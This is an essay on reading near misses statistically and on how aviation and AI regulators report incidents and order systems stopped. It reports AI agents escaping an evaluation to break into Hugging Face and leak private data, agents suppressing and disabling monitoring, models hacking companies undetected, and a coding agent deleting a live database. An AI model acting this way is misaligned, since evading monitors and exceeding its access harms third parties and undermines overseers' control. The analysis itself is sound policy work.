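Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 11 times in six weeks in autumn 2026 without hurting anyone. California took this as a warning, but someone else could have taken it as evidence that the mistake rarely hurts people. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes the same ambiguity in aviation, where a narrowly avoided collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can handle it.

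Counting near misses is not enough to show how likely a disaster is. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives one month of figures from four US airports with equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided on the taxiways that month. Atlanta had 21 cases in which two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, and Memphis had five. But Memphis was much less busy, so its rate was about 3 per 10,000 interactions, compared with 0.8 at Atlanta. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have been better at moving aircraft close together safely.

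### Two estimates that move in opposite directions

The rate of disasters is the product of two numbers:

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss escalates

Strictly, the first number must include the events that escalated, since they began the same way. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly divides the risk of harm from AI into the chance of a failure and the chance that a failure does harm.

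A new near miss raises the estimate of how often near misses happen, and its harmless ending lowers the estimate of how likely one is to become a disaster. The estimated chance of a disaster is the product of the two, and whether it rises or falls depends on which one the analyst knew better beforehand.

Suppose ten near misses happen in a year and all end harmlessly. One analyst already has good evidence, equivalent to 100 past events, that about 1% of near misses escalate, but has only a vague idea of how often they happen. A second analyst knows that about ten happen each year, but has only a rough estimate, based on evidence equivalent to ten past events, that 10% escalate.

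| | Analyst who knew the escalation chance | Analyst who knew the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses per year | 1, revised to 5.5 | 10, unchanged |
| Chance of escalation | 1%, revised to 0.9% | 10%, revised to 5% |
| Expected disasters | One in 100 years, revised to one in 20 | One a year, revised to one in two years |

The first analyst's estimate of the danger rises fivefold and the second's falls by half. Both have reasoned correctly from the same ten events.

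Regulators of older technologies often resemble the first analyst. The US nuclear regulator calculates the chance of escalation from a model of the plant, and the FAA assumed that one 737 MAX crew in 100 would fail to handle a false MCAS activation. The calculation for the 787's batteries, by contrast, tested only how often they failed. AI developers have no comparable evidence about how often failures occur or how likely they are to escalate.

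### What ten harmless near misses can rule out

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Here, a works like a count of the near misses that escalated, and b like a count of those that did not. The distribution's average is a / (a + b), and each harmless near miss adds 1 to b.

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every chance of escalation from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is a reasonable starting point for an analyst who knows nothing about it. After ten harmless near misses, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 11), which has an average of 1/12, or about 8%. The analyst can then be 95% sure that the true chance, p, is below 24%, the value that solves (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05.

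The classical method uses no starting belief and finds the highest escalation chance at which ten harmless outcomes in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives 26%. Ten near misses without a death are therefore compatible with a process in which one in four near misses ends in disaster.

The upper limit on the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmless near misses so far. It takes about 100 of them to bring the limit down to 3% and about 300 to reach 1%. A 1% chance per near miss would still be alarming for a disaster that could kill thousands of people.

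If n near misses happen in T years, their rate is n/T. If all of them end harmlessly, the upper limit on the chance that a near miss escalates is about 3/n. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the disaster rate of about 3/T, which does not depend on n. An analyst with no outside knowledge of how near misses escalate therefore learns little more about the highest plausible disaster rate from 300 harmless near misses than from T years without a disaster. To learn more, the analyst has to study how the near misses happened and what stopped them from escalating.

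### Why AI incident counts do not fit the calculation

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how much a system is used. The rate can be calculated for driverless cars in California because companies must report the miles they drive as well as their collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much they are used and how likely people are to report problems. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents falls by a third.

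AI agents have no measure of total use equivalent to miles driven for cars. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent failures and weaknesses disclosed since 2022, but it has no total number of agent runs from which to calculate a rate. In 336 of the records, an agent based on generative AI itself acted, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved real harm.

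That 24% mostly reflects which kinds of record people submitted or published, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that an incident escalates. In the whole registry, 285 records came from researchers demonstrating or reporting a weakness, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 202 came from attacks or failures in actual use, and 179 of those involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if agents were no safer. Most of the harm was also far short of a disaster. In one typical case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database.

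Better detection also distorts the count of near misses. When Anthropic's models hacked into three companies, nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI will probably find more near misses per run with its new automated monitoring, even if its agents behave no worse.

An analyst can correct for better detection of near misses by adjusting both their count and the chance that each one escalates. Suppose a developer used to notice one near miss in ten and now notices all of them. The count rises tenfold, but the escalation chance falls to a tenth of its old value, because the developer would have noticed a disaster in either case. The estimated disaster rate stays the same. Combining the new count with the old escalation chance would wrongly make the danger look ten times as great.

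*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that public databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. The databases also define incidents differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes "near harm", while the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, classes events that could plausibly have led to harm separately as hazards.

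*Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to show how much unreported events could matter. If half of all relevant events had gone unreported, the true figure behind the agent registry's 24% could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the missing events did harm, to 62%, if all of them did.

The calculation also assumes that near misses are independent. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions, but the agents came from one family of models, worked on the same evaluation and left each other messages. Counting each agent's break-in as a separate near miss would greatly overstate the evidence. If ten near misses amount to two independent ones, the 95% limit on the escalation chance rises from 26% to 78%.

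Kumar and colleagues tested for one form of dependence between records by treating those from the same publisher as a block. This widened their 95% range for the share of records with real harm from 20–29% to 15–38%, about the range that 50 independent records would give, although they had 336. The true uncertainty could be greater, because different publishers may report on the same campaign.

Finally, the system has to stay the same from one near miss to the next. An airliner type changes slowly, so a near miss from five years ago is still useful evidence. OpenAI's best public model went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in the second half of 2026. If only three of ten harmless near misses involved the current model, the limit based on those three alone is 63%. The older events still provide some evidence, but nobody knows how much. A more capable agent might get further after its first break-in,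 which would raise the chance of escalation, while stronger isolation should make break-ins rarer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models of incident data are inadequate on their own. They propose that expert panels use the data to place each type of AI harm in one of six phases, as public health agencies do with epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". This system would help a government notice that a common harm such as deepfake fraud was spreading. It would help less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because the phases mainly describe how often a harm occurs.

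### How people interpret a lucky escape

People tend to find near misses more reassuring than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards, even when the statistical risk has not changed. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

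This design matters because feeling safer after a harmless near miss can be reasonable, but only for someone who, like the second analyst in the table, is unsure how often such events escalate. If the data already give a reliable estimate of the chance of failure, a few lucky outcomes are no reason to lower it.

The way people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hazards such as hurricanes. People took more risk when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. A developer that reports an agent's escape as "contained" may therefore leave its staff less cautious than one that explains how few barriers were left.

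Airlines have done better than the people in these experiments, but only with familiar dangers. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined US airlines using data from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines learned from near misses of a recognised kind that had already caused accidents, but may have failed to learn from other kinds. Georgetown University gives the example of a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000, after a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. This is discouraging for AI, because an agent escaping from a test is a kind of incident that has never caused a disaster.

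The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle came back each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called "normalization of deviance". In her account, most of those involved believed they were following the rules, which makes the problem harder to fix than recklessness.

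Many safety managers assume that minor events reliably predict major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. That implies a fixed chance of 1 in 330 that an accident causes a major injury. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. Critics object that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes, so a factory can prevent hundreds of cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. The nuclear regulator's scores support the critics, since two precursors accounted for most of the risk in a decade.

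Heinrich's idea is still useful for a single, well-defined hazard whose minor and major events begin the same way, such as aircraft passing too close to each other.

### Thousands of close approaches at Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that passes beneath the approach to the airport's Runway 33.

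Soon after the crash, an FAA data-sharing programme gave investigators figures that the agency had not been using to monitor the risk. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, or about one for every 11,000 take-offs and landings, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

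The larger number overstates the danger, because many of those pilots could see each other and were deliberately keeping apart. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close approach, so the count depended on which data were used. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) compared the main sources for the investigators.

| Source | What it counted | Average |
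|---|---|---|
| Reports by pilots | Close calls with helicopters | About 18 a year |
| Radar, two helicopter routes | Aircraft within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
| Radar, two helicopter routes | Aircraft within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Radar, wider airport area | Within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

None of the close approaches in those 39 months ended in a collision. By the rule of 3/T, the record was still compatible with collisions as often as every 13 months, and thousands of harmless approaches could not rule that out. A longer record without a collision would have lowered this upper limit on the collision rate, if the airport had operated the same way throughout.

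One widely used indicator made the airspace around Washington look safer than average, but it left out the part of the approach where the two paths came closest. Airliners carry equipment that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Around Washington it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The equipment does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

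The layout of the route was much better evidence. The NTSB calculated in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) that a helicopter flying over the east bank at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the airport or flew too high. In the 13 months up to the crash, 49% of helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the height limit at least once.

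The main remaining defence was for the helicopter's pilots to see the airliner and avoid it. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* how years of success had weakened that defence. Controllers expected it to work because it always had. An Army instructor admitted sometimes replying to a warning about distant traffic before spotting the aircraft. On the night of the crash, the helicopter's crew twice said they could see the jet, but they did not know they were about to hit it. The jet's pilots noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. Homendy used Vaughan's phrase for this gradual decline.

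Washington's own controllers had identified the danger before the crash. The right warning is easier to pick out in hindsight, and FAA staff watching many airports had some excuse for overlooking one with fewer cockpit alerts than average. But after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of the controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the idea in later years, and the FAA did not act on it. The FAA also refused to mark the danger areas on pilots' charts, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. An automatic system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

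The FAA would not have had to ground any aircraft. In March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close that stretch of the route whenever airliners were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same strip in the opposite direction. Those landings made up about 4% of arrivals, and those takeoffs about 5% of departures. The closure would have inconvenienced the police and the Coast Guard, but even a small chance of a collision would have justified it. A week after the NTSB's report, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether.

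The NTSB named three FAA failures in its probable cause finding: putting the route so close to the runway approach, not regularly reviewing the routes and the available data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

*US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to safety recommendations "unacceptable". The NTSB uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long, so it does not mean the FAA rejected all 11 recommendations. The FAA said it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had ordered controllers to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

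The main dispute is about ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots about them. The NTSB's simulations suggest it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had still not said whether it would write a rule requiring the equipment. In July its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By September the House and Senate had passed rival bills.

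## Who can order an AI system stopped

The FAA had the authority to close the helicopter route at Washington but did not use it before the collision. No US agency has a similar standing power over AI models, so developers decide for themselves which to release and withdraw. Of the three main laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), only the European Union's allows a regulator to take a model off the market.

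### How developers decide on a release

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards a model needs before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The policies METR first compared in 2024 all used capability thresholds. If tests suggest that a model could, for example, seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to add stronger safeguards.

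OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee can reverse it.

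Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches a threshold, the company prepares a safety case before release, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic used to tie fixed safety standards to capability thresholds. Since February 2026, it has relied more on regular risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable.

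In early 2026, none of these frameworks named a type of incident that would oblige the company to withdraw a model. OpenAI promised to review its safeguards if it found good evidence that they were not working, but did not commit to any particular response. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did mention withdrawal, though it depended on a finding about what the model could do rather than on an incident. If a model already in use turned out to need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic could not provide even temporary ones, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

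Capability thresholds can stop a model before anything goes wrong, as OpenAI's did with Astra in August 2026. But they correspond only to aviation's type certificate. The frameworks had no equivalent of the airworthiness directive, which covers faults found after approval. OpenAI already knew that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable hackers, because it was testing them for that. It learned from the incident that they would use those skills outside the test.

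### How far the comparison with Boeing holds

An AI developer mostly writes the requirements for testing its own systems, and nobody outside the company can overrule its testers. This differs from delegated certification in aviation, where Boeing's authorised representatives work to the FAA's requirements and the agency can overrule them.

California has narrowed this gap a little. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the law makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments, but objects that it lacks verification.

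A developer can also change its published commitments. SB 53 requires it only to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause training. Boeing, by contrast, could not have rewritten the special conditions that the FAA set for the 787's batteries.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026 that come closer to delegation. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Outside auditors should be more independent than Boeing's own employees, unless they depend on the developer for their next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to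 Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsom's expert panel has suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove most of that pressure.

One argument for letting developers write the rules for now is that aviation's requirements grew out of decades of tests and accidents, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether an agent will respect its limits. Having a regulator also doesn't guarantee a halt. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from anyone. But under US law, OpenAI could probably have released the model as long as it followed its own framework. For that reason, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the government should set binding standards and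 require independent audits.

### What developers have to report

An aircraft manufacturer must tell the FAA about certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. These include flight control malfunctions and fires caused by a system failure, even if no one was hurt. The AI laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which it defines four kinds:

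- access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, without permission, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

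Only the last of these can be a near miss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have counted on that ground.

A later episode comes closer to the fourth definition. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that was a critical safety incident depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, and has some reason to decide that it was not a critical safety incident.

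SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report must say whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of the model (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). SB 53 therefore covers models that customers have never used, which avoids the gap in aviation's definitions that excluded the fire on a parked 787.

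The public will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) found that nobody can obtain them through a records request, and that companies may remove trade secrets from the versions that lawmakers see. The state will publish its first annual summary in 2027. Other developers therefore cannot use the reports to check their own systems for the same weakness, the way airlines can check their aircraft after an airworthiness directive.

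New York nearly adopted a broader definition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have covered incidents that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. The final version drops the prohibition and takes most of its definitions from SB 53, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

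Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Near misses do not qualify, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

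A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. The code mentions near misses only as background that a developer might include when reporting something worse.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time that its models had hacked into three companies, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until somebody did.

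### Existing powers to stop a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The law calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can act before a serious incident occurs. A panel of independent scientists can warn the EU's AI Office that a model poses a specific risk to the Union, and the office can then evaluate the model. It may also talk to the developer first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. If the Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate", it can restrict the model. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A near miss that nobody had to report could therefore lead to a model's withdrawal in Europe.

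The European Commission's power to take a model off the European market is the closest existing equivalent to grounding an aircraft, but it only covers what companies sell in Europe. A model withdrawn there could still run in California, where training and testing would also continue. Most of the 2026 incidents came from that internal work.

The US government has relied on export controls, which are meant to govern who abroad can obtain a technology. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. The government had never before applied such controls directly to a model's weights. In the same month President Trump signed an order that made safety assessments of frontier models voluntary and ruled out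 compulsory licensing before release.

The suspension of Fable showed that the US government can stop a model when it wants to. But export law doesn't specify how safe a model must be for Americans to use, so it gave Anthropic no safety standard to meet.

A court could also order changes. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bonta argues that OpenAI has become a "public nuisance" under state law by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. That objection is fair to the extent that an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, which had similar incidents. Bonta also sued four months after the intrusion, and a contested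 case could take years.

### The proposals for emergency shutdown

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would give California its own power to stop an AI system. He had called for them in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that had worked alone and together to defeat companies' security measures. A panel of four outside experts advised on the recommendations.

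California would be able to order an immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

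Under that condition, California probably could not have used the power against OpenAI in July, because OpenAI was already shutting the models down, though slowly. The power would matter more if a company's managers were part of the problem, as they were at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The power would also give a developer a reason to act before the state did.

The requirement to prove that a shutdown works may be more useful than the order to shut down. OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of one model family, and a kill switch failed during its September breach. An official's order would not have sped up either shutdown.

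Newsom's announcement does not define an emergency or describe an appeals process, so a bill would have to do both. Aviation offers a reasonable model for appeals, since an airline can challenge an FAA order in a federal appeals court but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it. California's lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

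In Congress, the most detailed shutdown proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems. In November Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, was pressing for a vote before the end of the year.

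Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require a company to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system or shut it down. Defying an emergency order would cost the company up to $20 million a day. That maximum exceeds the daily revenue of any system that earns less than about $7.3 billion a year.

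The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and only systems offered to others. These limits are surprising given when its sponsors introduced it, because the intrusion into Hugging Face began in a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and should not have to report every success, but it should end when the behaviour reaches a computer outside the test.

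The bill's second limit is that it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt for months after its release, and OpenAI replaced its best public model several times in 2026.

Speed is a problem for both proposals. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. California's panel would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but even then officials would usually hear about an incident after it was over. An order to stop the system could prevent a repeat, as grounding aircraft does, but only the developer could stop an incident in progress.

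| | Reporting deadline | Do near misses count? | Who could order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only certain kinds of deception by a model | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Much as in California | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No | European Commission |
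| California's recommendations | 48 hours | Wider reporting, not yet defined | The state, if the company refuses to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Not if they happen in structured tests | Department of Homeland Security |

Other federal proposals differ on how much danger should justify intervention. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics objected that the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. An emergency power needs some threshold, but a near miss seldom proves that a catastrophe is imminent. The FAA, by contrast, could ground the 737-9 without showing that another panel was about to come off.

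*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan bill from July, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves officials and courts to work out how likely a disaster must be. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November, three House members published an outline of a broader safety bill, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

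Federal action could also weaken the states' powers. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on incident reporting and audits. On 19 November, Trahan's office said in a summary that more protective state laws would survive, but it had not released matching bill text by the end of the month. Depending on the final wording, Congress could cancel California's shutdown power before anyone had used it, without creating a federal power to replace it.

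### From limiting a feature to removing a model

An order to stop can be partial. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, described what a developer can do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed much of their approach from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents in advance.

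The mildest measures a developer can take are to block particular users, allow only approved ones, or cap the number of requests. These work against misuse by a few people but do less about a fault in the model itself, which could affect any customer.

A developer can also restrict the model by filtering certain answers, forbidding high-risk uses, or removing tools such as internet access and code execution. Removing tools is often the most useful measure for agents, because an agent without a network connection can still write a report but cannot break into another company's systems. The safeguard Anthropic added to Fable was one such restriction, and it made the model less useful to customers.

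The last step is full removal, in which the developer takes the model off the market and, in the extreme case, deletes it. Companies may hesitate, O'Brien and colleagues expected, because removal costs them revenue and disrupts every business that has built a product on the model. The researchers recommended that developers warn customers in their contracts that access may change suddenly, and plan in advance how to respond. The decision is much easier if the developer has a tested older model without the fault to offer instead.

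Suddenly withdrawing a model could harm some customers. A hospital or a power company that depends on it needs time to switch to something else, so a developer might cut off risky tools at once and withdraw the rest over several days. An airline can cancel a flight before take-off, but an agent may be halfway through changing a company's records when the order to stop arrives. A safe shutdown therefore needs a way to finish or reverse what the agent was doing.

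### What nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models that the developer, or another company under contract to it, runs on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. The developer can delete the original files, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove its copies, but neither can delete the copies people have already downloaded. A regulator could prohibit their use, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the users, many of whom might live in other countries.

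Users can also retrain a published model, for example to remove its safeguards, and pass on the altered version. Repairing a fault in a later release does not fix the copies people keep. In this respect a published model is more like the instructions for building an airliner than the airliner itself. Nobody can reliably stop a model once it is published, so publishing one needs stronger evidence of safety than releasing a model the developer can withdraw.

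A developer cannot recall a stolen model any more than a published one, and may not know about the theft. Withdrawing a model also does not stop models that other companies have trained on its answers, a process called distillation. Those models belong to the other companies, and may have inherited some of the original's abilities and perhaps some of its faults.

Even a developer with full control of a model cannot undo what the model has already done. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but by then the agents had copied some private data into public datasets. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but private data that strangers may have downloaded stays exposed even if the model is shut down.

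## The case for and against halting AI after a near miss

Shutting down a model cannot undo what its agents have already done, so the case for a halt depends on what it would prevent or what people could learn from it. In autumn 2026, executives, scientists and politicians drew very different conclusions from the same AI incidents, often by comparing AI with aircraft, cars or nuclear plants.

### The positions and who holds them

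Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has drawn the comparison with aviation. At a conference on 15 September, he said that some accidents were unavoidable with a new technology and named the FAA and the NTSB as models to copy, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He thinks companies should learn as much as they can from each accident and keep safety work ahead of capabilities. Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) adds that he wanted developers to be ready to slow down or stop when they cannot control the risks.

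Altman described only part of what makes aviation safe. The NTSB is independent of the airlines and manufacturers it investigates, and the FAA can ground an aircraft while the investigation continues. OpenAI investigated its own agents, with some outside help, and decided for itself what to stop.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants a much broader halt. On 10 October, the day after Anthropic disclosed its agents' actions on government websites, Marcus's *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) called on the US government to impose a temporary recall until companies could fix the agents. He compared them to cars with defective brakes. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI and thought the industry's internal controls were "nowhere near what the world expects for a nuclear power facility".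 Robinson was describing how OpenAI organised its safety work and said he was not a scientist.

Marcus's recall would go further than most car recalls. Waymo, for example, has recalled its whole fleet several times without taking it off the road. The case for a recall was stronger in October than in July, because Anthropic had just reported unintended actions during ordinary work, and customers were already using one of the models involved. But most of the damage in 2026 came from internal tests and training, which a recall would not have stopped.

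Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also compared agents to cars with faulty brakes, but to defend a smaller step. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he supported OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. He argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, and that AI agents should not be held to a lower standard. He would slow deployment until developers have addressed such risks, and continue the research needed to understand them. He conceded that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. This weakens the comparison, because engineers know fairly well what happens when brakes fail, while the harm from a disobedient agent depends on what it can access.

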